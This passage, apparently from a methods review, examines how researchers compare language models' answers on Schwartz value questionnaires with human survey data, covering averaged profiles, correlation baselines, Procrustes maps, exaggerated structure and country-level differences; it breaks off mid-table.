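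Researchers can stop spread from confusing a comparison by fixing it in advance. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, had 35 people and 12 models arrange the same 140 moral statements in nine columns, from −4 to +4. Each column held a set number of statements, with only eight in the top one. Every completed arrangement therefore has the same level and spread, and only the shape can vary. This prevents Model A's kind of error from affecting the comparison, but it also means the method can't detect that error.

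The human arrangements in this study fell into three shared viewpoints, defined by 22, 8 and 5 people. One stressed empathy and protection, another stressed civic decency, and the smallest stressed liberty and accountability. An average over all 35 people would lean heavily towards the largest group, so a model could match it closely while having little in common with the other two. Zheng and colleagues also found that a favourable overall score could hide poor agreement in one part of the value circle.

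In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) tested ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, on 47 questions from the European Social Survey, 21 of which were the PVQ-21 portraits. They asked each model every question 20 times, took its most frequent answer, and compared that with the answers of 50,116 respondents. For each question, they divided the gap between the model's answer and a respondent's by the number of options and subtracted the result from 1. On the questions that all the models answered, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.745 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.581.

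A score of 0.581 is lower than two respondents would get on average if each picked options at random. This formula would give them about 0.67 or more, whatever the number of options. Real people do not answer at random, so that figure is only a rough benchmark, but six of the ten models fall below it. The formula also uses uncentred answers, so a model can lose points for using a different part of the scale even if it ranks the values as people do. The gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 may therefore come from the overall level of their answers, from their priorities or from the 26 questions unrelated to Schwartz's values, and we cannot tell which from the score alone.

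*Do LLMs Have Values?* reports the least favourable result. It compares 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of beliefs. The researchers converted both sets of answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values and compared them using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one set of profiles would have to shift and change shape to match another. The two most dissimilar countries were 0.484 apart. Most of the models were further than that from even their nearest country, and differences between averages accounted for about 92% of the squared distance. On a simpler measure, the straight-line distance from the average human profile, the human baseline was 0.527. Claude Opus 4.6 was close to that, at 0.608, while GPT-5 was at 0.974 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.505.

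These distances are hard to reconcile with correlations around 0.9, perhaps because of the conversion to Schwartz's values. The World Values Survey asks about many topics besides the goals that Schwartz's portraits describe. In the converted scores, universalism ranks first and power second for the human baseline, whereas people who answer Schwartz's own questionnaires rank power last almost everywhere. Most of the large commercial models score highest on stimulation, which models do not favour on PVQ-40. The distances also appear to include differences in the overall level of scores, since one of the five human types in the study is low on all ten values, which would be impossible after centring. The study is good evidence that models answer this survey differently from any country's population, but weaker evidence about how they rank Schwartz's values.

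### What averaging does to a comparison

High correlations between averages come about partly because averages are unusually easy to match. The invented human profile shows why. Its variance across the ten values, which is the mean of its squared scores, is 0.254. Suppose that this profile is the true average of a large population, and that each person's own profile adds independent variation to it, with a variance of 0.5 on every value. That is a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. A person's profile then has a total variance of about 0.754, of which everyone shares 0.254. The expected correlations follow from these figures:

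- two people: 0.254 / 0.754 ≈ 0.34
- one person and the true average: √(0.254 / 0.754) ≈ 0.58
- the mean of 100 people and the true average: √(0.254 / 0.259) ≈ 0.99

The last figure is high because averaging 100 people divides the variance of the personal part by 100, from 0.5 to 0.005, and leaves the shared part unchanged. Treating a person's departures from the average as independent across values is a simplification, since someone who departs from the average on tradition will probably depart in the same direction on conformity. With only ten values, the correlations between actual pairs of people would also vary widely around 0.34, and about one pair in six would have a negative correlation.

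A model that always gives the true average would give the same answers for everyone, so its answers would carry no information about how Ana differs from Cho. Yet its correlation with the average would be 1.0, far above the typical person's 0.58. It would also correlate better with a typical individual (0.58) than another individual does (0.34). By either comparison, it would look like the most typical member of the population. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) finds this pattern in real data, with predictions that follow the average answer to each question but contain little information about how a given person departs from it.

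Model A, which exaggerates the average by doubling its scores, also correlates at 1.0 with the true average and at 0.58 with a typical person.

### Seventy-five models and 376 people

Lau and colleagues saw this effect when they studied what people and models think an AI system should prioritise. They first asked 11 models open-ended questions about what it means for an AI to function optimally, and sorted the replies into six themes: performance, adaptive capacity, social good, ethics and responsibility, relational integration (building trust with users) and agency (setting and pursuing goals independently). They then had 75 models and 376 American adults rate two items per theme from 0 to 10. These themes are not Schwartz values, since a person who thinks an AI should have little agency may still prize independence in their own life. The two groups also answered in different roles, the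 models "as an AI model" and the people "as an AI user".

The researchers designed a fidelity score to compare the profiles. It multiplies the Pearson correlation between the centred profiles by 1 / (1 + RMSE), where RMSE, the root mean square error, is the square root of the average squared difference between them. A model therefore needs both the right shape and the right spread to score well. In the invented population above, Model A would score 1.0 × 0.66 = 0.66, because its exaggerated profile lowers the score by about a third. A typical person would score about 0.34. RMSE depends on the units of the answer scale, so fidelity scores from ratings out of 10 are not comparable with scores from a six-point questionnaire.

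The averages show how large the exaggeration was.

| Theme | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and responsibility | 9.81 | 6.93 |
| Social good | 9.74 | 7.25 |
| Performance | 9.24 | 6.73 |
| Adaptive capacity | 9.04 | 7.46 |
| Relational integration | 8.83 | 6.88 |
| Agency | 1.79 | 3.55 |

On average, people rated the first five themes 3.5 points above agency, and the models rated them 7.5 points above it. The gap was 5.5 points among the quarter of models with the highest fidelity and 8.9 points among the quarter with the lowest. That lowest quarter still had an average correlation of 0.933 with the human profile, so nearly all of these models would have passed a test based only on correlation. Newer or more capable models did not generally have higher fidelity. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest, at 0.575, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.303 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.313.

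Lau and colleagues conclude that most models reproduced the human order and that the weaker ones mainly exaggerated it. The table supports the claim about exaggeration better than the claim about order. Across all six themes, the two columns have a Pearson correlation of 0.98 but a Spearman correlation of only 0.49. Without agency, the Pearson correlation over the remaining five themes falls to 0.04. People put adaptive capacity first and ethics third, while the models put ethics first and adaptive capacity fourth. The average model and the average person both rate agency low, and that one theme produces almost the whole Pearson correlation, much as power does for Model B. The five other human averages lie within 0.73 points of one another, so their order may not be very reliable. Individual models may also follow the human order better than the average of all 75 does.

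The researchers scored each person against the human average in the same way. The median person had a fidelity of 0.317, and 56 of the 75 models (74.7%) scored higher. Lau and colleagues suggest that this is because the models produce regular, prototype-like profiles, whereas each person has idiosyncrasies that lower the score. They reject the reading that most models are more human than most humans. The averaging argument also leads to this outcome, and it explains why models can score above the median person even though their gap between agency and everything else is twice the human one.

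### Baselines for a correlation

To judge a correlation between average profiles, we need to compare it with other correlations. Most of the figures below come from the invented population, and the last comes from Schwartz and Bardi's samples.

| Compared with an average human profile | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Average of 50 people, against 50 others from the same population | 0.96 |
| One person | 0.58 |
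| A profile in which only power differs (Model B) | 0.73 |
| Another society's average | 0.80 or more in 83% of samples |

The first row is a split-half comparison. The researcher divides the human sample at random, averages each half, correlates the two averages, and repeats this with many different divisions. The result shows how precisely the sample estimates the human average. If two halves correlate at 0.85, no one should expect a model to reach 0.95. Each half is smaller than the full sample, so the researcher adjusts the figure upwards with the Spearman–Brown formula. If the halves correlate at r, the reliability of the full sample's average is 2r / (1 + r). In the example this is 0.98, and its square root, 0.99, is the highest correlation that could be expected from even a perfect model with those 100 people.

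The comparison with individual people guards against the opposite mistake of calling a model representative because it correlates highly with the average. If a model correlates with the average more closely than nearly everyone in the sample does, that shows how regular its answers are. The researcher should leave each person's answers out of the average that person is compared with, because in a small sample they noticeably raise the correlation.

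For claims about a particular population, the most important baseline is another society's average. A model's correlation of 0.85 with Americans may reflect only the order of values that most countries share. To show anything specific to Americans, the model has to match their average more closely than other countries' averages do, and more closely than it matches those other averages. Even different human samples can have surprisingly different averages. The average profile of the 47 Americans in *Knowing But Not Doing* correlated at 0.79 with published international figures, below the 0.91 between the models and those Americans. In the invented population, sampling error alone would lower the correlation for 47 people only to about 0.98, so the gap more likely comes from differences between Americans and the international sample, or between questionnaires, than from chance.

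A correlation over only ten values is also imprecise. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.90 over ten values has a 95% interval from about 0.62 to 0.98. This interval is rough, because the formula assumes the ten values are a random draw from a larger set, and they are not. It is still a good reason not to rank a model at 0.93 above one at 0.88. Using PVQ-RR's 19 values adds less precision than 19 separate values would, because several of them are halves or thirds of the same broader value.

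Two checks address the problem more directly. The researcher can resample the human respondents and the prompt wordings with replacement and see how much the correlation changes. The researcher can also recalculate the correlation leaving out one value at a time, starting with power, which raises it most in the example. If the correlation falls from 0.90 to 0.50 without power, the model and the people agree mostly about power.

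### When a study needs only averages

Some studies only need averages. A company choosing between product ideas, for example, can use a model that correctly predicts which one buyers prefer on average, even if the model could not predict any single buyer's preference. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a strong result of this kind. Across 57 surveys on personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses, model answers reproduced the human ranking of purchase intent at about 90% of human test–retest reliability. Test–retest reliability is a sensible baseline because people who take the same survey twice do not reproduce their own ranking perfectly either.

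This is a fair defence of matching averages, and it holds for values too when the question is about an average. But psychologists already know the usual order of the ten values, so getting it from a model doesn't save anyone a survey. The model may also have learned the order from published results. Wightman and colleagues chose the European Social Survey partly because models' training data probably includes the questions and findings of the World Values Survey, and the same may be true of the PVQ. Generated averages would be more useful for new questions or for populations that no one has surveyed. For those uses, researchers need to show in comparable cases that the model's average is closer to the true one than the nearest human average already available.

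How the results will be used also determines which kind of match is good enough. A high correlation is enough for a researcher who only wants to know which value comes first, but not for one who wants to know whether people care about security enough to give up some freedom for it. That depends on the size of the gap between the two values, and models tend to exaggerate gaps. An average can also mislead when a population is divided. If half the people rate tradition at +1 and the other half at −1, a model that always answers 0 matches the average exactly but doesn't match anyone's rating.

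A match with human averages also does not show whether any one simulated respondent resembles the person it stands for. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) points out that many evaluations of simulated respondents use an aggregate distribution as their human reference, so they never compare a simulated respondent with an individual person.

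## Testing whether a model's values relate to one another as people's do

A model can rank benevolence first and power last on average and still produce an implausible population, such as one in which the people who care most about others also most want to dominate them. Schwartz's circle is a claim about which values tend to go together in the same person. To test a model against it, researchers correlate the values across many questionnaires completed by the model, draw the correlations as a map, and measure how far this map differs from one based on human answers.

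### From correlations to a map

The data form a table with one row per completed questionnaire and one column per value. Correlating every pair of columns gives 45 correlations for ten values, or 171 for the 19 values of PVQ-RR. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) then plots each value as a point on a flat map, so that strongly positively correlated values lie close together and negatively correlated ones lie far apart.

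An idealised case shows where the circle comes from. If the ten values sit at equal steps of 36 degrees and any two correlate at the cosine of the angle between them, neighbours correlate at 0.81, values three steps apart at −0.31, and opposites at −1. A common way to turn a correlation r into a distance is √(2(1 − r)), which gives 0.62, 1.62 and 2.00. These are the straight-line distances between evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, so MDS can draw this map without error. Human correlations are weaker and less regular. No flat map fits all 45 distances exactly, so MDS looks for the arrangement with the smallest total error.

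The direction in which such a map points is arbitrary. One program may put power at the top and another at the bottom left, although the distances are the same. A Procrustes comparison removes these accidental differences in four steps:

1. Move both maps so that their centres coincide.
2. Rescale them to a common size.
3. Rotate the model's map, and flip it if necessary, until its values lie as close as possible to the same values on the human map.
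4. Square the distance that remains for each value and add up the results.

With the usual scaling, the mismatch runs from 0 to 1. It equals 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the coordinates of the two aligned maps.

### Two traps in the correlations

A correlation divides the covariance of two sets of scores by the product of their standard deviations. If one value gets the same score in every run, its standard deviation is zero and the correlation is undefined. This happens more with models than with people. In *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, Hyland, Newsham and Prince gave PVQ-RR to GPT-4o mini 300 times without naming a value it should hold. When the model answered the items one after another in a single conversation, universalism-tolerance had the same average in all 300 runs. Universalism-concern had a standard deviation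 of 0.03, which two or three unusual runs could produce. Software will calculate a correlation with a standard deviation that small without a warning, even when nearly all the runs have the same score.

Centring can hide a lack of variation in a model's answers. Suppose a model answers 6 to every benevolence and universalism item in every run, while its other answers vary. The correlation between the raw scores for the two values is undefined, because neither score varies. After centring, both scores equal 6 minus the run's average, so they correlate at exactly 1. The map would then show two neighbouring values close together, as the theory predicts, although the model never varied its answers to either. Researchers should therefore check the raw standard deviations and count the distinct profiles before centring.

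Centring also pushes correlations downwards. A respondent's ten centred scores sum to about zero, so the variance of that sum across respondents is also about zero. This variance is the sum of the ten variances and the 90 covariances, counting each pair twice. If every value has the same variance v, then 10v plus 90 times the average covariance equals zero. The average correlation is therefore −1/9, or about −0.11, whatever the respondents are like. For 19 values it is −1/18, or about −0.06.

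If scores are centred on each respondent's mean, a correlation of −0.10 between benevolence and power is not a sign of conflict, because ten unrelated values would show about the same correlation. If the scores are left uncentred, respondents who rate everything highly make all the values seem compatible. A shift that affects every pair equally doesn't show which values are neighbours, so researchers should look at the differences between correlations and treat the human and model scores in the same way.

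### What counts as a small mismatch

Rotating one map to fit another in a Procrustes comparison always produces some agreement, even when the maps are unrelated. If the human map is n values evenly spaced around a circle and the other map is n randomly placed points, the average similarity, defined as 1 minus the mismatch, is 1.5/(n − 1). The benchmarks below apply the same measure to other simple maps. They are approximate for real data, because the human map is not a perfect circle.

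| Map compared with an even circle of ten values | Similarity, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ten points placed at random | 17 on average |
| One of the two main oppositions exactly right, the other missing | 50 |
| Four clumps, one for each broad group of values | 82 |
| The same circle | 100 |

The four clumps are openness to change (including hedonism), self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence. All the values in a clump lie at the same point, so a model that could not tell stimulation from self-direction, or conformity from tradition, could score 82. With 19 values, random points score about 8 (a mismatch of 0.92) and four clumps score about 80 (a mismatch of 0.20).

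A round shape is weak evidence in itself. A flat map can't show all the values equally far apart, so when they are, MDS tends to spread the points over a ring or disc. The important evidence is the order of the values around the circle.

### Five kinds of prompt and the human circle

In the version published in 2025, Rozen and colleagues compared six models (GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models) with the PVQ-RR data from 49 cultural groups. The table summarises the mismatches across the models at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

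| Prompt type | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Demographic description | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Name | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Model-written persona | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Value prompt | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

Without a persona, GPT-4 had a mismatch of 0.92 at temperature 0, no better than expected from random points. At this temperature, the only planned difference between runs was whether the portraits described men or women. If that produced just two distinct answer sheets, every correlation would be 1 or −1, and the map would show how the pronoun affected the model's answers. Gemma 2 27B gave some values exactly the same score in every run, so Rozen and colleagues could not calculate its mismatch. Gemma 2 9B's mismatch rose from 0.42 to 0.82 when they raised the temperature from 0 to 0.7. Such a large change suggests that maps made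 without personas are mostly noise.

With value prompts, the models came much closer to people. Most of the mismatches were below 0.20, the benchmark for four clumps, so the models also placed values correctly within the broad groups. Rozen and colleagues also report correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 with the human structure, but this appears to be the same finding in another form, because a mismatch of 0.23 corresponds to a correlation of √(1 − 0.23) = 0.88, and a mismatch of 0.10 to one of 0.95.

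Models sometimes matched people's average ranking of values without matching how those values relate to one another. Rank correlations between the models' and people's average profiles were 0.75 to 0.85 for the value prompts, but they were about as high for prompts that produced much worse maps. When Gemini 1.0 Pro answered under different names at temperature 0, its printed ranks correlate with the human ones at 0.84, but its map fit the human one poorly, with a mismatch of 0.71.

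Rozen and colleagues ordered the 19 values by their distance from the prompted value to see how value prompts produce the circle. The prompted value scored highest, followed by its neighbours, and scores kept falling towards the opposite side of the circle before rising again. Averaged over all the prompts, the scores resembled a cosine curve in every model except Gemma 2 9B.

Such a curve is enough to create the circle. Suppose that a prompt for the value at angle φ gives every other value, at angle θ, a score of cos(θ − φ). If the prompts are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation between two values across prompts is the cosine of the angle between them. In this idealised case, MDS draws a perfect circle. The simulated respondents need to differ only in the value given in their prompt. This can't be the only way to produce the circle, however, because Gemma 2 9B did not follow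 the curve and still had mismatches of only 0.10 and 0.11.

### Mixing value prompts into a population

These models are now old. Yehudai and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with PVQ-40 on seven open models, among them Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. For each of the ten values they wrote a prompt such as "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power", followed by a definition of the value. They ran each prompt 100 times at a temperature of 0.7, then combined the runs into simulated populations in five ways:

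- equal shares for the ten value prompts
- shares based on how many people put each value first, ignoring people without a dominant value
- the same human shares, with the people without a dominant value divided equally among the ten prompts
- the same human shares, with unprompted runs standing in for the people without a dominant value
- larger shares for the prompts that brought a particular model closest to the human correlations

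The fourth mix did best on average, with similarities from 76.8 for GPT-OSS-20B to 88.4 for Llama-3-70B. All the models produced a recognisable circle. The results table and the introduction describe these scores as correlations, but the method section defines them as 1 minus the Procrustes mismatch. A score of 80 therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89 between aligned coordinates, so readers who compare these scores with correlations in other papers will underrate them.

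Treating zero as the starting point could also make the models' scores look better than they are. Yehudai and colleagues report no score for a random map, which would average about 17 for ten values. All seven models score far above that, but the result is less impressive against the benchmark of 82 for four clumps, since three of the seven fall below it even with the best mix. Because a model can lose points in many ways, the score alone can't show whether those three distinguish all ten values or only four groups.

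The choice of mix made little difference, with equal shares averaging 79.4 and the best mix 82.8. Yehudai and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that an unprompted model is the best stand-in for people without a dominant value, but a structure score can hardly test that. If 53% of a population, the share they assume, sat exactly at the average of everyone else, all the variances and covariances would shrink by 53% and every correlation would stay the same. More than half of the simulated people could therefore give identical answers near the average, and the map would barely change.

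The same study tested whether the models' values predict their other answers as people's values do. The researchers gave the models five further questionnaires and correlated each value with each result, for instance universalism with the likelihood of donating to an environmental group. They then correlated these results with those from human studies. Averaged over the seven models, this second correlation was 0.78 for choices in a game about charity, 0.73 for everyday behaviour, 0.64 for personality, 0.45 for donation causes and 0.39 for helpfulness. Qwen3-235B had the highest overall average, 0.68, while Llama-3-8B scored −0.04 on helpfulness.

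These figures support a general resemblance, but the individual numbers are uncertain. The human data for the charity game come from 46 business students, and in a sample of that size a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.54. The significance tests don't help much, because they compare the average of 100 resampled correlations with zero, and drawing more resamples would make almost any result significant without adding data. All the "behaviours" are questionnaire answers or hypothetical choices, so the study shows only that a model's answers to one questionnaire fit its answers to another.

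### Do the prompts supply the structure?

One objection is that the prompts themselves produce the circle of values, because they come from the same theory that the circle appears to confirm. Researchers tell a model to care about tradition, find that it also scores high on conformity, and report that its values are structured like people's.

The usual reply is that each prompt names only one value and the model supplies its relations to the others. A model that did only what the prompt asks would raise the named value by, say, two points and leave the other nine alone. If a researcher used the ten prompts equally often, every pair of values would then correlate at −0.11, because whenever one value is raised the others are not. All the values would be equally far apart, so they would not form a circle. The difference between neighbouring and opposite values therefore has to come from something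 the model learned in training.

Other prompts lead to the same conclusion. In the study by Rozen and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B had a mismatch of 0.12 when the prompts contained only names, almost as good as with value prompts. At the higher temperature, Gemma 2 27B did slightly better with demographic descriptions (0.15) than with value prompts (0.17). Hyland and colleagues also told GPT-4o mini to reject a value. The personas who rejected stimulation or self-direction ended up close to those who embraced conformity, security or tradition, which are on the opposite side of the circle, although the prompts for rejection did not mention these values.

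Models' internal activity also provides evidence about how their values relate. For *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2026), Han, Lim and colleagues collected models' replies to 26,334 real user queries, with and without an instruction to prioritise a value. For each value and condition, they derived a direction in the network by comparing internal activity when a reply expressed the value with activity when it did not. The directions for prompted and unprompted replies partly overlapped, and the shared components reproduced the relations that Schwartz's theory predicts. Models therefore seem to represent these relations even without an instruction to prioritise a value.

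The wording of the prompt still matters. Yehudai and colleagues also tried prompts that gave only the name of a value, without its definition. With these prompts, the expected oppositions appeared less consistently in a test on statements about politics, ethics and personality. Their definition of tradition mentions being humble, devout and respectful, and their definition of conformity mentions politeness, obedience and self-discipline. A reader who had never heard of Schwartz could guess from these definitions that the two values belong together.

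*Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) estimates how values relate from the wording of survey items, without asking a model to play a respondent or answer questions. The researchers converted the text of each PVQ-RR item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. At first almost all the items looked similar, partly because they share the same form ("It is important to her to..."). The researchers therefore subtracted the average embedding of all 57 items from each one, a method they call SQuID. This is the same operation as centring, with each position in the list treated as a respondent, and it produced the missing negative correlations.

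With the best embedding model, the similarities between the 19 values correlated at 0.74 with the human correlations across all 171 pairs, so the wording of the items accounted for 55% of the variation in them. The resulting map, made without any questionnaire answers, was roughly circular. After it was aligned with the human map, agreement was 0.88 on one axis and 0.82 on the other. Subtracting the squares of these figures from 1 gives a rough mismatch of 0.23 to 0.33.

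The text-only map is the most useful baseline for Rozen and colleagues' results, since both studies used PVQ-RR and the same human data. Value prompts, with mismatches of 0.10 to 0.23, did as well as the map or better, while prompts without a persona did worse. The value-prompted models therefore capture something beyond the similarity of the items, but much less than a comparison with random points would suggest.

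The embedding models' training data may have included the questionnaire and Schwartz's theory. Pellert and colleagues consider this a minor problem because they never told the models what they were trying to reconstruct. That is a reasonable defence of their method, but it hardly matters for judging simulated respondents. A chatbot may have been trained on the same texts, and knowledge of either the questionnaire or the theory would let it produce the circle without reproducing any real person.

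So the objection is wrong about where the relations come from but right about what they prove. A model that has learned which values go together will produce the circle whichever people it imitates, even invented ones. Nearly every human population has a similar map, so a good map is evidence that the model has learned these relations, but not that it has simulated a particular population.

Researchers can make the test stricter by leaving out runs whose prompts named either of the values being compared, such as benevolence and power. In the imaginary model that only follows the prompt, neither value would vary across the remaining runs, so the correlation would be undefined. If a real model still shows a clear negative correlation between benevolence and power, the prompt did not create it by raising one of the two values.

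### Structure across people and within one person

The human circle describes differences between people, and one person's values may not change from day to day in the same pattern. Suppose that people who care a lot about achievement generally care less about benevolence. The same people might still care more about both on a busy working day, when they want to do well and help their colleagues, and less about both on holiday. Achievement and benevolence would then be negatively correlated between people but positively correlated over time within each person.

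Psychologists have found that the distinction matters in practice. In *Between- and Within-Person Structures of Value Traits and Value States*, Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021) separated what people generally care about from what matters to them at a given moment, and examined the structure of each both between people and within individuals. They found four different structures, each with a different interpretation. Rozen and colleagues and Yehudai and colleagues both cite this work when they describe the human circle, but they use the circle found by comparing people with one another as their standard.

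For a model, differences between personas correspond to differences between people, and differences between repeated runs of one persona correspond loosely to changes within a person. A study that pools 15 runs of each of 20 value prompts mixes the two. Because answers vary far more between prompts than between runs of the same prompt, the pooled correlations mostly reflect how the prompts differ. They can't establish whether the answers within a single conversation could have come from one coherent person, which is what Rozen and colleagues set out to test. To separate the two kinds of difference, a researcher can average the runs of each persona and correlate these averages, then subtract each persona's average from its individual runs and correlate what remains.

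In Hyland and colleagues' runs without a value persona, the second structure depended heavily on how the researchers asked the questions. When GPT-4o mini received all 57 items in one prompt, Cronbach's alpha reached an acceptable level (at least 0.60) for 16 of the 19 values. When it received each item in a separate prompt, alpha was close to zero for all 19, as one would expect of independent draws. The consistency in the first case came from the shared text, so it does not show that the model had stable priorities before it began to answer.

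The distinction also helps to explain the poor results that Zheng and colleagues got when they compared maps from their 140-statement sorting task. They built the human map from the participants' three shared viewpoints, using each statement's place in those viewpoints as its coordinates. They built each model's map from the main patterns of variation between ten runs of one fixed prompt. The human map therefore shows how people differ from one another, while a model's map shows how its answers to the same prompt vary.

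After alignment, the coordinates of the two maps correlated at only 0.04 to 0.37, with GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 the highest. Because the method can rotate the maps freely, random arrangements would score roughly 0.1, so several models did no better than chance. Three models gave no usable map in at least one condition. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, for example, produced the same order in all ten runs at both temperatures, which left no variation to analyse.

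This design put consistent models at a disadvantage. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated almost the same order each time, with an average correlation of 0.997 between runs at temperature 0, but its map correlated at only 0.07 with the human one. GPT-5.1 varied much more, with a correlation of 0.47 between runs, and its map correlated at 0.37 with the human one. A person who sorted the statements ten times in nearly the same way would probably seem to have clear values, but in this design the differences between runs determine the whole map, even when they are tiny.

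The low scores are therefore weak evidence against the circles that other researchers found with value prompts. A fairer comparison would give the models 35 or more different personas and build their map the same way as the human one. This criticism does not affect the study's finding that the models' average orders also had little in common with the three human viewpoints. Across models and temperatures, the correlation with the closest viewpoint had a median of 0.14 and never exceeded 0.33. Rewording the prompt for GPT-5.1 changed its average order so much that the versions correlated at only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7. A model's answers may depend more on the prompt's wording when it sorts 140 statements than when it answers a 40-item questionnaire.

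### Structure that is too strong

Procrustes comparisons don't measure how strong the relations are. Suppose that neighbouring values correlate at 0.20 in people and opposite values at −0.20, while the model's correlations are 0.80 and −0.80, with the other pairs exaggerated to match. Common versions of MDS arrange the values in circles that differ only in size, and the comparison then rescales the circles to match. The measured mismatch is zero, although a person's score on one value predicts their scores on several others much more closely in the model's population than in the real one.

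Studies of political and social attitudes suggest that models do exaggerate in this way. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) compares correlations between survey answers from four models with those from real respondents, mostly on opinion questions. The models' correlation was stronger than the human one in 98.2% of 738 comparisons. On the opinion questions, the median correlation was 0.13 for people, 0.48 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.64 to 0.70 for the other three models. Claude Opus 5 was the closest to people, but its correlations still differed from theirs by an average of 0.28 per pair of questions.

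Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, reached a similar conclusion with 28 models. They gave the models demographic personas and compared their answers to 52 attitude questions with those in the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Among other things, they measured how much of the variation in answers a single underlying dimension could explain. This share would be 100% if everyone's opinions lay on one line from left to right. It was substantially higher in the models than in people, and the models lacked some of the weaker patterns found in people's opinions.

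They then held the demographic traits constant, in effect comparing respondents of the same background. This weakened the links between beliefs far more in the models than in people. A model apparently gives an older churchgoer from a small town all the opinions that usually go with that description. Among real people with the same background, those who favour stricter laws on one issue still tend to hold related views on others, for reasons the description doesn't include.

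Both studies measured attitudes rather than values, and neither used the PVQ, so the exaggeration may be larger or smaller for Schwartz's ten values. But the same mechanism should apply to value prompts, which describe a person by a single priority. Every simulated person who values tradition would then be a typical one, whereas some real people put tradition first and adventure second. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) calls the evidence on relations between variables thin, and advises evaluators to count a structure cleaner than the human one as a failure.

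Following that advice requires a measure that can detect when a model's correlations are stronger than people's. The simplest is the mean absolute difference between the 45 correlations for people and the same 45 for the model, reported with the typical strength of each set. In the example with correlations of 0.20 and 0.80, the Procrustes mismatch is zero, but the model's correlations differ from people's by 0.60 for both neighbours and opposites.

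## Checking differences between countries and social groups

A model can reproduce the relations between values and still produce much the same answers for Swedes, Bulgarians, nurses and farmers. To check for this, researchers use the model to simulate respondents from many groups whose real members have answered the same questions. They then average the simulated answers within each group and compare these averages with the human ones, one value at a time.

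A model's country averages can differ from people's in their order, their level and the size of the gaps between them. Suppose that people in three countries average 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0 on tradition, and a model's respondents average 4.4, 4.5 and 4.6. The order is right, and the correlation across the countries is 1. But the model's scores are one point too high on average, and the gap between the lowest and highest country is a fifth of its true size.

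This correlation is calculated across groups for one value, whereas the correlations between average profiles were calculated across ten values for one population. A model that puts benevolence above power for every population will do well on the profile correlations, even if it ranks countries on tradition at random.

### Variation between and within countries

Countries differ less in their values than people within a country do. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three data sets: students and teachers from 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and World Values Survey respondents from 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and rejected strong claims that culture determines values. Only conformity seemed well suited to measuring culture as a shared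 system of meaning.

The intraclass correlation measures the share of all the variation in answers that lies between groups. Hanel, Zarzeczna and Haddock (2019), in *Sharing the Same Political Ideology Yet Endorsing Different Values*, calculated it for PVQ-21 in 20 European countries and Israel. Among people in the political centre, the country accounted for 8% of the variation on average, ranging from 2% for stimulation to 12% for benevolence. The figure for conformity was only 5%, so the exception that Fischer and Schwartz found does not stand out in this European sample.

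People with the same political label don't all share the same values either. Respondents on the far left varied more than centrists on all ten values, and those on the far right varied more on all except conformity. A model that gave every far-left persona the same profile would be especially inaccurate, because that group is among the most varied.

The share also depends on the topic. For centrists in the same survey, it was 12% for attitudes to immigrants and 15% for trust in institutions. *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (Palikot, Haas and Kryś, 2025) found averages across 59 countries of 31% for questions about sexuality and 26% for religion, but only 9% for views of science and technology. A good result on attitudes to homosexuality therefore doesn't show that a model can tell countries apart on Schwartz's values, where the differences are smaller.

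If 8% of the variation lies between countries, two people from the same country typically differ only about 4% less than two people from different countries. A model that predicted each person's answer to be their country's exact average would have a correlation of 1 with the country averages, but only √0.08, or about 0.28, with individual answers pooled across all the countries. It would predict the same answer for everyone in a country, so it could not predict how people within that country differ.

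Here are nine invented people from three countries, with their own answers on tradition and a model's answers for the same people in the same order.

| Country | Own answers | Model's answers | Average of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2 | 3 |
| Centre | 3, 4, 5 | 5, 4, 3 | 4 |
| South | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 | 5 |

The correlation between people and model is +1 across the three country averages but −1 within each country, because the model gives the highest answer to the least traditional person. Across all nine people, it is 0. A correlation across countries therefore can't show whether the model matches people within a country, and a correlation that pools everyone mixes differences between countries with differences within them.

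### Naming the country

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) reports this check on two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. The personas were based on real participants in Round 11 of the European Social Survey, with 685 people from each of 30 countries. A full persona contained 20 facts, from age and education to political orientation and internet use. The 42 questions covered subjects such as trust in parliament, immigration and happiness. None was a PVQ portrait, so the results are only indirect evidence about values.

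For each question, Wang correlated the model's 30 country averages with the human ones. The table gives the median correlation over the 42 questions for Qwen answering in the first person, followed by three comparisons that use no model.

| Source of the country averages | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Persona with age, gender and birth year | −0.03 |
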